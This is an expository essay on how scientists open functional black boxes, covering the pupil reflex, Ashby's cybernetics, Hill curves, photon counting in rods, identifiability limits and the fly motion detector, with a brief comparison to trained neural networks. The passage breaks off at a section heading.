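# Mechanistic explanation of functional black boxes in the life sciences

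## What is a functional black box, and what does it mean to open one?

A functional black box is a system that researchers describe only by how its outputs depend on its inputs, with no claim about its parts. Physiologists, psychologists and geneticists routinely use such descriptions, because an organism's response to light, food or a drug is usually easier to measure than what goes on inside it. Opening the box means finding out what its parts are, what each one does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour of the whole. Philosophers of science call such an account a mechanistic explanation. The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel have written much of the modern literature on what a mechanistic explanation requires and how scientists arrive at one.

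### The pupil in light

A person's pupil narrows when a torch shines into their eye and widens again when the torch is taken away. A researcher with a dimmable lamp and a camera can measure this response by setting a brightness, waiting for the pupil to settle, recording its width, and repeating this at other brightnesses. The width ranges from roughly 8 millimetres in the dark to about 2 in strong light, and the points in between fall on a fairly smooth curve. This curve is a *stimulus-response relation*, the measured dependence of a system's response (here, width) on the stimulus (here, light).

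Someone who has only the curve relating light level to pupil width has a functional black box. The curve gives the width for each light level, and it would be just as accurate if a different mechanism inside the eye produced the same widths.

The narrowing of the pupil is the *phenomenon*, the behaviour or capacity of a whole system that somebody wants to explain. The *mechanism* is what produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Craver requires a good deal more than this of an explanation. In the eye, roughly, cells in the retina respond to light and send signals along the optic nerve to the midbrain. Other nerves run from there, through a relay behind the eyeball, to a ring of muscle in the iris, which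 contracts and narrows the pupil.

Researchers find that out largely by *intervention*, which means changing one variable to see what else changes. Turning up the lamp is an intervention, but only on the input. Atropine, a drug that eye doctors use to widen the pupil, makes it possible to intervene on a part, because it blocks the chemical signal from the nerve to the ring muscle. After the drops, light no longer narrows the pupil, although the patient still sees the light. So the signal to the muscle matters for the narrowing, and seeing the light is not enough to cause it. Measuring more points on the curve would not have shown this. For many philosophers in this field, including Craver, to call one component a cause of another is to claim, roughly, that one could change the second by intervening on the first.

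### Describing, predicting and explaining

The curve describes what the pupil does. A researcher can also use it to predict the pupil's width at a brightness that nobody has tried. With enough data these predictions can be excellent, but even excellent predictions don't amount to an explanation.

Being able to predict something is not enough to explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a flagpole. You can calculate its height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but is not part of the storm's explanation. The example closest to the pupil is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It correctly predicts that a gas heated at constant pressure expands, but it only states in general form the behavior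 that needs explaining. The gas expands because its molecules move faster when it is hotter and strike the walls of the container harder.

Answering "how does the pupil narrow?" with the pupil's curve has the same defect, because the curve only restates in numbers what the question asks us to explain. A functional black box is what Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan call a *phenomenal model*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a model describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates the relation between them (such as drowsiness, for the pupil), but leaves out the relevant causal structure inside.

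"Because the lamp came on" is a good answer to the question of why the pupil narrowed just now, and giving it requires no knowledge of the iris. The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished explanations of what caused an event (etiological) from explanations of what inside a system makes it able to do something (constitutive). The complaint against the curve concerns only constitutive explanation. Some critics of mechanistic explanation think its defenders deny that input-output laws ever explain anything, but these critics confuse the two kinds of explanation.

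### Ashby's sealed box

The black box began as a practical problem in electrical engineering. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and organisms, describes an engineer who is given a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Sometimes the problem arose literally, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby, a British psychiatrist, saw the same problem in the clinic, where a doctor tests a patient with brain damage and tries to work out from the patient's speech which mechanisms are at fault. A psychologist studying a rat in a maze and a child learning how a door handle works the latch face the same problem.

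What can the experimenter get from such a box? Before anything else he has to choose which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch, because any real system has indefinitely many of both. Then he keeps a record, which Ashby calls a protocol, of the input and output at each moment. In Ashby's worked example the input has two settings, α and β, and the output has four possible states, f, g, h and j. After seventeen readings the experimenter can boil the record down to a table of what follows what:

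| Input setting | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

The table lets the experimenter predict, for example, that if the output is h and the input is at α, the next output will be j. He can make such predictions whether the box contains valves or mice. Ashby argues that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, everything the experimenter can learn with the box closed comes from rearranging the protocol, the record of those inputs and outputs.

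The cell is missing because state g appeared only once, at the very start, and no input setting leads back to it. Ashby calls such states inaccessible, and they are a common problem in animal research. An animal that has learned something cannot become naive again, so the psychologist uses a new animal and assumes it is similar enough.

The table also depends on every cell having a single entry, and the first attempt often fails this test. Ashby's example is a pendulum 40 centimetres long. An experimenter draws it aside to 30 degrees, lets go, and notes its position every quarter of a second: 30 degrees, then 10, then 24 on the other side. He then releases it from 10 degrees as a check, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3. The position "10 degrees" therefore has two different successors. The experimenter left out a variable, because in the first run the bob was already moving when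 it passed 10 degrees. Once he records angular velocity as well as angle, each state has exactly one successor.

Ashby argues that a system, for scientific purposes, is a list of variables that somebody has chosen, and that much of research consists of revising the list. Rats on controlled diets behaved in ways that seemed inconsistent until Frederick Gowland Hopkins identified the importance of vitamins. Likewise, the same lamp setting produces different pupil widths depending on how long the person has been sitting in the dark and whether she is looking at something near. A physiologist has to hold these variables constant, add them to the inputs, or settle for regularities in the averages. Obtaining a clean stimulus-response curve is therefore an achievement, even if the curve doesn't explain the mechanism inside.

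Yet no amount of care over the variables will establish what is inside the box. In Ashby's words, "The behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely." For example, a network of electrical relays that should conduct only when two relays are both switched on can be built with two contacts in series, but the mathematician Claude Shannon had shown that an indefinitely large number of other wirings would also work. Even a mechanical device and an electrical one can behave identically. In the first, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The second is a circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the right values, the two give the same sequence of outputs for any sequence of inputs, however long they are tested, so an observer who cannot see the parts between input and output cannot tell them apart.

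### Bunge and the behaviourists

Mario Bunge, an Argentine physicist and philosopher, gave the idea a general mathematical form in *A General Black Box Theory* (1963). In his theory, channels connect the box with its surroundings, and the response is a functional of the input. The response at a given moment can therefore depend on the whole history of the input as well as its present value, and the dependence need not be linear. Bunge works through a box that transmits its input perfectly, one that damps it and one that amplifies it. The theory covers physical, biological and social systems alike because it leaves out both the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli. Bunge calls it superficial for this reason, as a plain description. He built it to show what a purely external approach can and cannot do.

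Some scientists were content to stop there. Behaviourists, who dominated American psychology for several decades before the 1960s, held that psychology should look for laws connecting stimuli with observable behaviour, and they distrusted talk of hidden mental causes. In *Phenomenological Theories*, Bunge classes their stimulus-response psychology with thermodynamics and gives the two usual reasons for admiring such theories: they are very general, and they do without doubtful hidden entities "such as atoms or will". The discovery that atoms exist somewhat weakens the second reason.

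### Black, grey and glass boxes

Biologists who want to see inside a black box rarely open all of it at once. Craver and Darden (2013), in *In Search of Mechanisms*, describe the strategies biologists use to discover mechanisms, and much of this work consists of turning a sketchy account into an adequate one piece by piece. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, classifies boxes by how much researchers know, so a box's label changes as they learn more. A box is black when they know neither the component nor its function, grey when they know or suspect the function but not which parts and activities carry it out, and glass once they have good evidence for the component itself. A description that still contains black or grey boxes is a *mechanism sketch*.

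Ashby's black box is the whole system, while a black box in a mechanism sketch may be one gap among parts that researchers already understand. The pupil's response to light shows how the two uses are related. At first the whole eye is a black box. Researchers then infer that it must contain one part that detects light and another that changes the size of the opening, which gives two grey boxes. These become glass boxes when anatomists and physiologists identify the retinal cells and the ring muscle and can support both claims with experiments.

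*The Product Guides the Process* (Darden, Pal and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with mucus, whose black box was only partly opened at the time. The search for such a disease's mechanism starts from an association between a mutation and a set of symptoms, with one large black box between them. Geneticists found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989. Its protein carries chloride ions across the membranes of certain cells, and researchers have studied these early steps thoroughly. The later steps remained black boxes, and nobody could fully describe how the faulty chloride transport damages the lungs or explain why patients with identical mutations differ in how ill they are.

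Darden and colleagues argue that how far a black box needs to be opened depends on the purpose. A doctor who hopes to replace the faulty gene may be able to leave most of the intermediate steps unexplained, whereas a chemist designing a drug to repair the protein may need its three-dimensional shape. Each field also has a level at which its descriptions stop. For molecular biologists, Darden notes, this is normally the level of molecules and cell organelles. Without such a level, no box would ever count as open, since every part has parts of its own.

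### Networks that anyone can read

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through *layers* of simple *units*. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which goes on to the next layer. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last gives a score to each possible label, such as "cat" or "bus". Programmers don't choose the weights, which usually start out random. During *training*, a procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the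 result is a *trained network*. The large language models behind chatbots are networks of this general kind, with billions of weights, and they begin by learning to predict the next piece of a text.

People also call these networks black boxes, which is strange by Ashby's standard because anyone who has the file can print every weight, record every activation, or change a single number and run the same input again. Inaccessible states are not a problem either, because a saved copy restores the network exactly as it was. (A customer who can only send text to a company's model and read the reply does have Ashby's sealed box.) But the owner of the file still lacks an account of which units work together and what they accomplish. None of Darden's colours quite fits this case, since a grey box has a known function and unknown parts, whereas here all the parts are visible and their functions are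 mostly unknown.

What does it take to open a functional black box, as physiologists have done with the pupil's response to light and geneticists have partly done with cystic fibrosis? Can researchers open a trained network in the same way, or do the two kinds of box have little in common besides the name?

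## What can stimulus and response alone reveal about the inside?

Ashby showed that behaviour does not single out one set of connections inside a box. How much behaviour does reveal depends on what the experimenter measures and what they already know about the parts. The pupil's curve is the simplest kind of measurement, with one settled response for each steady stimulus. Experimenters can also record how a response unfolds over time, or how often it fails to occur.

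### The steepness of a curve

A dose-response curve plots the size of a response against the amount of a drug or other substance. Many such curves fit the *Hill equation*, which the physiologist Archibald Hill proposed in 1910 to describe how haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, takes up its load:

response = xⁿ / (Kⁿ + xⁿ)

Here x is the dose, the response is a fraction of its maximum, and K is the dose that gives half the maximum. The exponent n, the Hill coefficient, sets how steep the curve is. For human haemoglobin, x is the pressure of oxygen, K is about 26 millimetres of mercury and n is about 2.7. The oxygen pressure in the lungs is about 100 millimetres of mercury. Since 100²·⁷ is roughly 251,000 and 26²·⁷ is roughly 6,600, haemoglobin there carries 251,000 / (251,000 + 6,600), or 97 per cent, of its full load. The table compares this with an imaginary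 haemoglobin that has the same K and an n of 1.

| Oxygen pressure (mm of mercury) | Load with n = 2.7 | Load with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (lungs) | 97% | 79% |
| 40 (resting tissue) | 76% | 61% |
| 20 (working muscle) | 33% | 43% |

Real haemoglobin releases nearly two thirds of a full load of oxygen between the lungs and a working muscle, whereas the imaginary one would release little more than a third.

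The steepness of the curve also gives a clue to the inside. If a molecule has several identical, independent binding sites, each is full for a fraction x / (K + x) of the time, so n = 1 however many sites there are. A binding curve with n above 1 suggests that the sites cooperate, so that oxygen on one makes the others bind oxygen more readily. For binding at equilibrium, n cannot exceed the number of sites. A value of 2.7 therefore requires at least three sites, and haemoglobin has four.

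The inference is weaker if the experimenter measures a later effect instead of binding. A membrane channel that opens only when two sites are both occupied will also give a curve steeper than n = 1, even if the sites do not cooperate.

In 1965 Jacques Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that haemoglobin's sites cooperate because the whole molecule switches between two shapes, one that binds oxygen weakly and one that binds it strongly. In this concerted model, all four subunits change together, and each oxygen that binds makes the strong-binding shape more likely. In the sequential model, which Daniel Koshland, George Némethy and David Filmer published a year later, each subunit changes shape as it takes up its own oxygen, and the change makes binding easier for its neighbours. The models differ on whether an empty subunit can already have the strong-binding shape. With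 suitable constants both fit the oxygen curve well, so that curve can't be used to choose between them. A binding curve with n below 1 for identical sites would have counted against the concerted model, which cannot produce sites that hinder one another.

A Hill coefficient of 1 doesn't identify a mechanism either. In *The membrane current of single rod outer segments*, Baylor, Lamb and Yau (1979) recorded from single toad rods, the receptor cells for dim light. The peak electrical response to a flash followed the Hill equation with n = 1, reaching half its maximum at about one photon per square micrometre. Enzymes with a single binding site follow the same equation, but in a rod, light sets off a chain of reactions that shuts off a steady current, and the response levels off once there is no current left to shut off.

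### Impulse responses and white noise

A curve of settled responses leaves out timing. To include it, an experimenter can give a very short pulse and record everything that follows, which engineers call the *impulse response*. For a linear system this one recording is enough to predict the response to any stimulus at all. (A system is linear if doubling the stimulus doubles the response, and if two stimuli together produce the sum of what each produces alone.) Any stimulus amounts to a row of pulses of different heights. Each pulse sets off its own copy of the impulse response, scaled to its height, and the copies add up:

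r(t) = h(0)s(t) + h(1)s(t − 1) + h(2)s(t − 2) + …

In this sum, s is the stimulus, r is the response, and time runs in small steps. h(2) is both the impulse response two steps after the pulse and the weight that the stimulus from two steps ago has in the current response. The list of weights is the system's *kernel*.

Single pulses often work badly on living tissue. The response to a weak flash is lost in background noise, while a strong flash can change the state of the cells being tested. Physiologists therefore often use white noise as the stimulus. For the eye, this is a light whose brightness varies randomly, with each value independent of the ones before. Panos Marmarelis and Ken-Ichi Naka applied the method to the catfish retina in the early 1970s.

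The experimenter first subtracts the average from the stimulus, so that it has a mean of zero. To find h(2), the experimenter multiplies the response at each moment by the stimulus two steps earlier and averages these products over the whole recording. Every term in the sum above except h(2)s(t − 2) now contains the product of two independent random values, and such products average out to zero. The remaining term contains the square of s(t − 2), so the average is h(2) times the variance of the stimulus, and dividing by the variance gives h(2). The experimenter repeats this for every delay. For a nerve cell that fires brief electrical spikes, averaging the stretch of stimulus that came before each spike gives a kernel of the same shape.

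Suppose a retinal cell's kernel is positive at a delay of 50 milliseconds and negative at 100. The cell then fires most when the light was dim 100 milliseconds ago and bright 50 milliseconds ago, so it responds more to increases in brightness than to brightness itself. A curve of the cell's settled responses would not show this. But the negative part of the kernel might come from a neighbouring cell that inhibits this one, from receptors that tire, or from slow channels in the cell's own membrane, and a bump in the kernel need not correspond to any physical component.

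The kernel also misses part of the stimulus-response relation. A cell that fires equally at brightening and at dimming has a flat kernel, because the two cancel in the average. The mathematician Norbert Wiener extended the method to capture such responses by multiplying the response by *pairs* of earlier stimulus values. This gives a second-order kernel, which describes how two moments act together beyond the sum of their separate effects. The classic model of a motion detector, which multiplies the light at one point by the delayed light at a neighbouring point, has a response of this kind. Higher-order kernels need more data because they have more weights to estimate. With 20 time steps there are 20 first-order weights, 210 second-order ones and 1,540 third-order ones, so experimenters rarely go beyond the second order.

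### Counting photons from outside

In 1911 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz calculated that the faintest flash a person can reliably see delivers about 100 photons to the eye. Bialek recounts in his lecture notes *Photon Counting in Vision* that Lorentz then asked a physiologist how much of the light entering the eye fails to reach the retina. If the losses were large enough, human vision at its limit might count single photons.

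In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne published measurements of the least light a person can see, using themselves as observers. After his eyes had adapted to the dark, each observer answered yes or no to whether he had seen a small, very brief blue-green flash 20 degrees to the side of his gaze, close to where rods are most densely packed. They repeated the flash many times at each of several intensities and recorded the proportion he saw. They defined the threshold as the intensity at which he saw 60 per cent of flashes, and found that a threshold flash delivered between 54 and 148 photons to the surface of the eye, depending on the observer and the session.

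The cornea reflects 4 per cent of these photons, the lens and fluids of the eye absorb about half of the rest, and at least 80 per cent of those that reach the retina pass through it unabsorbed. The rods' pigment therefore absorbs at most 5 to 14 of the original 54 to 148 photons.

The flash covered an area with about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any two hit the same rod is about 4 per cent. So if a rod needed two photons to respond, nearly all such flashes would have triggered no rods. Since the observers saw most of the flashes at threshold, one photon must be enough for a rod. Pugh's *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* (2018) gives a more recent count of rods under the flash, closer to 240, which roughly doubles the chance of a double hit but leaves it far too low to explain how often observers saw the flash.

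The argument does depend on the estimates of how much light the eye loses, and these came from other measurements. Hecht and his colleagues had a second route to the number of photons that avoids them. An ordinary lamp emits photons at random, so a flash that delivers six absorbed photons on average will sometimes deliver three and sometimes ten. The Poisson distribution describes this variation. If the average is M, the probability of exactly j photons is e^(−M) × M^j / j!. Suppose an observer says yes whenever the retina absorbs at least k photons. The probability of seeing the flash is then the sum of these terms from j = k upwards:

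P(seeing) = 1 − e^(−M) × (1 + M + M²/2! + … + M^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The average M equals the intensity of the flash multiplied by a constant α, which covers every loss between the cornea and the pigment. When the percentage of flashes seen is plotted against the logarithm of intensity, changing α shifts the curve sideways, and only k changes its shape. If one photon were enough (k = 1), the intensity would have to rise about 22-fold for the observer to go from seeing 10 per cent of flashes to seeing 90 per cent. With k = 6, it has to rise only about threefold. The observers' curves fitted values of k between 5 and 8, which agrees well with the 5 to 14 photons from the energy measurements. However, the method becomes less precise as k grows. For k = 10 the rise is 2.3-fold, which is hard to distinguish from threefold with a few hundred yes-or-no answers.

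The observers differed in age and had very different values of α, as expected if older eyes let less light through, but their values of k were similar. Bialek warns against pooling such data, because averaging the curves of people with different α gives a flatter curve that fits no sensible k. Someone with only the average might conclude that the eye doesn't count photons.

Hecht and his colleagues attributed most of the variation in an observer's answers to the randomness of the light, but this part of their 1942 interpretation did not last. From 1956 the physiologist Horace Barlow developed a different account, in which the retina also produces signals in the dark and an observer has to decide how strong a signal to accept as a flash. As Pugh explains, experimenters tested this by asking people to rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no. Observers could then detect flashes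 with a third or less of the 90 photons that Hecht's observers had needed on average, though with more false alarms. The fitted k therefore partly measured the observers' caution, which could not be separated from biology using the shape of the original curve. This does not weaken the conclusion about rods, because with fewer photons it is even less likely that two will hit the same rod.

Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, applied the method to the smallest possible amount of light, using a source that can deliver exactly one photon. Subjects chose between two alternatives on each trial, and in 2,420 one-photon trials they chose correctly 51.6 per cent of the time, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

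Nobody recorded a single rod's response to a single photon until the 1970s. Baylor, Lamb and Yau (1979), in *Responses of retinal rods to single photons*, drew individual toad rods into a fine glass pipette and measured the current across the cell membrane. When they repeated a dim flash at a fixed intensity, the responses fell into two clusters, one at zero and one near 1 picoampere. They then varied the intensity and counted how often the rod responded. With an average of 0.1 absorbed photons per flash, a rod that needs one photon should respond to 9.5 per cent of flashes, and a rod that needs two should respond to 0.5 per cent. The toad rods' response rates matched the prediction for one photon.

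Later recordings also detected Barlow's noise. About every 50 seconds in complete darkness, a toad rod produces a response that looks exactly like its response to a photon. A monkey rod does so about every three minutes.

Rieke and Baylor (1998), in *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina*, describe rods as nearly perfect photon counters. To count this well, a rod must catch a large share of the photons, amplify the effect of each one, produce little noise in the dark and respond in much the same way every time. Researchers could have inferred most of these requirements from the 1942 result without looking inside the eye. But to learn how a rod amplifies the change in one pigment molecule into a current that an electrode can detect, biochemists had to identify the molecules involved, which they did during the 1970s and 1980s.

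### Two filters in series

Some questions about the inside of a black box cannot be answered from stimulus and response, however good the data. For example, a box might contain two simple linear filters in series, each of which smooths its input. When a filter's input jumps from 0 to 1, its output climbs towards 1 and reaches 0.63 after one *time constant*. If one filter has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and the other 100 milliseconds, stimulus and response cannot reveal which comes first.

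Whichever it is, the kernel of the whole box, with t in milliseconds, is

h(t) = (e^(−t/100) − e^(−t/10)) / 90

If the two time constants change places, the numerator and the denominator both change sign, so the formula stays the same. The table shows what happens after the input jumps from 0 to 1.

| Time after the jump | Between the filters, fast one first | Between the filters, slow one first | Output of the box, either order |
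|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 63% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 100 ms | almost 100% | 63% | 59% |

The signal between the filters is very different in the two boxes, so a single recording from an electrode placed there would distinguish them. White noise at the input would not reveal the difference, because both boxes have the same kernel and a linear system's kernel determines its response to every stimulus.

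A third box behaves the same way, but its filters are not in series. Both receive the input in parallel, and the output is 1.11 times the slow filter's signal minus 0.11 times the fast one's. From stimulus and response alone, an experimenter can establish that the box contains processes with time constants of 10 and 100 milliseconds, and can measure both accurately, but cannot determine how the processes are arranged.

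An internal mechanism is *identifiable* if the available evidence singles it out rather than leaving several that fit equally well. Identifiability is a problem for trained networks too, even when every weight is visible. Sometimes more data of the same kind would help, as more flashes would narrow down k in the photon experiment. But no number of flashes, clicks or minutes of noise will reveal the order of two linear filters.

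Most biological systems are nonlinear, and a nonlinearity between the two filters can reveal their order. Suppose something between them squares the signal. Fast fluctuations reach the squaring stage if the fast filter comes first, but mostly die out before it if the slow filter does. The two boxes therefore respond differently to the same white noise and have different second-order kernels. Whether the experimenter can identify the order thus depends on what lies between the filters, which may also be unknown.

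### Moore's machines

Edward Moore, an American mathematician, proved a more general limit in 1956. He studied sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states and in which the present state and the input determine the next state. Ashby's table of α, β, f, g, h and j describes one such machine. Moore showed that for any such machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some other experiment. This holds even if the experimenter has many identical copies of the machine.

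A box with a button and a lamp shows why. Each press switches the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. After a thousand presses, the experimenter concludes that the box has two states. But the box might also contain a counter that jams the lamp at press 1,001. One more press would rule that out, but not a counter set to 1,002. As Fields (2012) describes in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, observations can establish a minimum number of states for a system but never a maximum.

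Stimulus and response alone can never distinguish some machines. For example, a box that moves through a ring of four internal states as its button is pressed, with its lamp on, off, on and off in turn, behaves exactly like a box with only two states, on and off.

Moore also proved that a long enough experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows in advance the largest number of states it could have, the machine can get from any state to any other, and no two of its states behave alike. Biologists seldom know this maximum for an organism, although they often have reason to think that a mechanism that jams at the thousand-and-first trial is unlikely. Fields points out that Moore's theorem still allows ordinary scientific practice, in which researchers assume that a system has only the states they have found, build a model on that assumption and test it. They cannot, however,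 treat the model as proven complete.

### What prior knowledge adds

Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne could infer more than Moore's experimenter could because they already knew some of what was inside their black box. They knew from anatomy that the retina contains rods and roughly how many lay under the flash, and they knew from physics that light arrives in photons. They needed only the rods' sensitivity, which they worked out from the yes-or-no answers.

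*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the difference between predicting a system and modelling its parts, gives another example. In the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found that they were slightly unfair. In 1979 the physicist Edwin Jaynes used Wolf's totals to work out the shape of the dice. He knew that a die is roughly a cube, that the hollows marking the numbers remove a little material from each face, and that the last cut is the hardest to get even. He inferred that one die was slightly shorter between its 3 and 4 faces than in the other two directions, which anyone who found the die could check with callipers. Without knowing how dice are made, he could have learned from the same rolls only how often each face came up.

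The essay's other example is a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Turning the crank will never reveal how many gears are inside, but it can reveal a heavy flywheel, because the wheel's motion then depends on how the crank moved earlier as well as how it is moving now.

Stimulus and response data can show, with little other evidence, that a system has some memory, that it has at least a certain number of states or binding sites, or that it contains a process with a certain time constant. These data can also rule out mechanisms, as the photon experiments ruled out a rod that needs two photons to respond. To determine which of the remaining mechanisms is the real one, in what order its stages run, and what carries them out, researchers usually have to measure or change something between the input and the output.

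## How have biologists got from a response curve to a mechanism?

Insects turn to follow a moving scene, and muscles contract or relax when certain drugs reach them. Researchers had good models of both responses decades before they could examine the parts responsible. They eventually traced the insects' turning to a circuit of nerve cells and the muscles' response to a protein molecule.

### A beetle on a straw globe

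In the 1950s the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein and the physicist Werner Reichardt studied how the weevil *Chlorophanus* reacts to motion. A weevil inside a rotating striped drum turns along with the stripes. To measure this tendency, Hassenstein and Reichardt fixed a weevil in place by its back and gave it a lightweight globe to hold, made of forking straw paths. As the weevil walked, the globe rolled under its feet, and every few steps the weevil reached a fork and had to go left or right. The proportion of left and right choices showed how strongly it tended to turn. Its head stayed still, and the experimenters controlled what each eye saw.

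Hassenstein and Reichardt then reduced the moving pattern to a change of brightness at one facet of the eye, followed by another at a neighbouring facet. This was enough to make the beetle turn. It turned in the direction of the sequence after two brightenings or two dimmings, but the other way after a brightening followed by a dimming. This matches the sign rule for multiplication, in which two numbers of the same sign give a positive product and two of opposite sign give a negative one. They therefore proposed in 1956 that the beetle's nervous system multiplies the two signals.

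In their model, hundreds of identical detectors cover the field of view, and each takes signals from two neighbouring points, A and B. One half of the detector delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the signal from B. The other half delays the signal from B and multiplies it by the signal from A. The output is the first product minus the second.

Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, list what a detector of motion direction needs: inputs from at least two points, a difference in timing between them, and a nonlinear way of combining them. The combination must be nonlinear because a detector that only added its two signals would give the same average output for both directions.

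### One pass through the detector

Suppose inputs A and B receive light from points 5 degrees apart, and a bright spot moves from A's point to B's at 50 degrees per second. The trip takes 5/50 of a second, or 100 milliseconds. Suppose also that the detector delays signals by 100 milliseconds, and that each input gives a brief signal of +1 when its point brightens and −1 when it dims.

At 100 milliseconds the delayed signal from A coincides with the undelayed signal from B, so their product is 1. In the mirror-image half, the delayed signal from B emerges only at 200 milliseconds, long after A's signal has ended, so the product is 0. The output is 1 − 0 = 1. The table gives the results for this and other stimuli.

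| Stimulus | Delayed A × B | A × delayed B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot moves from A to B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bright spot moves from B to A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B flash together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady light gives both a constant signal of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A brightens, B dims 100 ms later | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The subtraction is useful because each half responds to steady light as strongly as to motion, and only subtracting one half from the other brings the response to steady light to zero. The last row reproduces the cases in which the beetle turned in the wrong direction.

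A detector with an exact delay would respond to only one speed. The actual model uses a smoothing filter, which spreads the signal from A over time, so that the output shrinks gradually as the speed moves away from the best one. For a regular pattern of stripes, the average output is proportional to

sin(2πd/λ) × 2πfτ / (1 + (2πfτ)²)

Here d is the angle between the two inputs, λ is the width of one dark stripe plus one light stripe, f is the number of such pairs that pass each second, and τ is the filter's time constant.

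The second factor is largest when 2πfτ = 1. With τ = 100 milliseconds, this happens when about 1.6 stripe pairs pass per second, which is a speed of 48 degrees per second if each pair is 30 degrees wide and 95 if each is 60 degrees wide. The detector therefore measures speed poorly, because its output depends on the width of the stripes as well as on how fast they move. With d = 5 degrees, the first factor is negative for stripe pairs between 5 and 10 degrees wide, so an animal that uses such detectors should turn against the motion of these stripes.

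Experimenters have found both properties in flies, though nobody designing a motion detector would want either. Borst and colleagues value the model highly because its predictions are quantitative and counterintuitive. The model passed a similar test in the beetle. From experiments with single pairs of light changes, Reichardt calculated how strongly the beetle should react to a continuously moving pattern. The measured reactions followed his curve closely over speeds from 2 to 2,000 degrees per second, with a peak near 50. In *Autocorrelation, a principle for evaluation of sensory information*, Reichardt (1961) presented the beetle's nervous system as a device for correlating signals.

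### Finding the cells in the fly

The model left open which cells carry out the computation, and even whether they multiply their inputs. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different operation for direction-selective cells in the rabbit's retina. In their detector, a delayed signal from one side vetoes the signal from the other. When something moves in the *null direction*, the signal and the veto arrive together, and the cell stays silent. Motion in the opposite, *preferred direction* lets the signal through before the veto arrives.

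Research on the question moved to flies, whose turning fits the same model. In the 1970s physiologists found large cells deep in the optic lobe, the *tangential cells*, whose voltage rises during motion in one direction and falls during motion in the other, like the output of the model's subtraction. But each tangential cell pools signals from a large part of the visual field, so the local comparison had to happen before the signals reached these cells.

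Anatomists had already drawn nearly all the candidate cells. The optic lobe consists of repeated columns, one for each point in the fly's view, and in one of the lobe's layers each column contains more than 60 types of cell. Two types, T4 and T5, looked promising because each comes in four subtypes, which end in four separate layers beside the tangential cells. In the 1980s, experimenters used a labelled sugar that active cells take up and found that each of these four layers responded to a different direction of motion. But T4 and T5 were too small to record from with the electrodes of the time, and the search stalled for decades.

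Genetic tools in the fruit fly *Drosophila* eventually let biologists get from the response curve to the mechanism. Geneticists bred thousands of strains that each carry a genetic switch active in only a few types of cell. Experimenters cross one of these strains with a second strain that carries a gene controlled by that switch. The offspring use the gene only in the chosen cells. One such gene makes a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and another stops a cell from passing on its signals.

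In 2013 Maisak and colleagues used the glowing protein to record from T4 and T5 while stripes moved past the fly. Each of the four subtypes responded to a different direction: up, down, front to back or back to front. T4 responded to bright edges and T5 to dark ones. Other recordings showed that none of the cells that send signals to T4 and T5 distinguish directions, so the fly must compute direction in T4 and T5 themselves.

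The recordings alone could not show that the fly uses these cells to see motion, but interventions did. Schnell and colleagues (2012), in *Columnar cells necessary for motion responses of wide-field visual interneurons in Drosophila*, blocked the output of T4 and T5, and the tangential cells stopped responding to motion. Other groups found that flies with both cell types blocked no longer turned with a moving scene. Maisak and colleagues then blocked one type at a time. Flies with T4 blocked still responded to moving dark edges but not to bright ones, and flies with T5 blocked did the reverse.

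The division of labour between T4 and T5 undermined the original argument for multiplication. In the 1956 model, a single detector handles brightening and dimming as positive and negative numbers, and the reversed turns follow because a positive times a negative is negative. The fly mostly handles brightening and dimming in separate channels, T4 and T5. Simulations showed that such channels can also produce reversed responses if the cells supplying them keep signalling for a while after brightness changes, so the reversed turns do not require multiplying signed numbers. Later recordings suggest that brightening and dimming do interact in T4 and T5, though not in the way the model describes.

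The fly does perform the subtraction, but at a later stage than in the model. In the model, each detector computes both directions and subtracts one from the other. In the fly, the tangential cells do the subtraction. T4 and T5 cells excite the tangential cells in their own layer and also excite intermediate cells, called LPi, which inhibit the tangential cells in the neighbouring layer, where the opposite direction is represented. The fly thus computes each direction once and uses the result twice. When experimenters silenced one group of LPi cells, the tangential cells still responded to their preferred direction, but their voltage no longer fell during motion in the opposite direction.

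### Two operations in one cell

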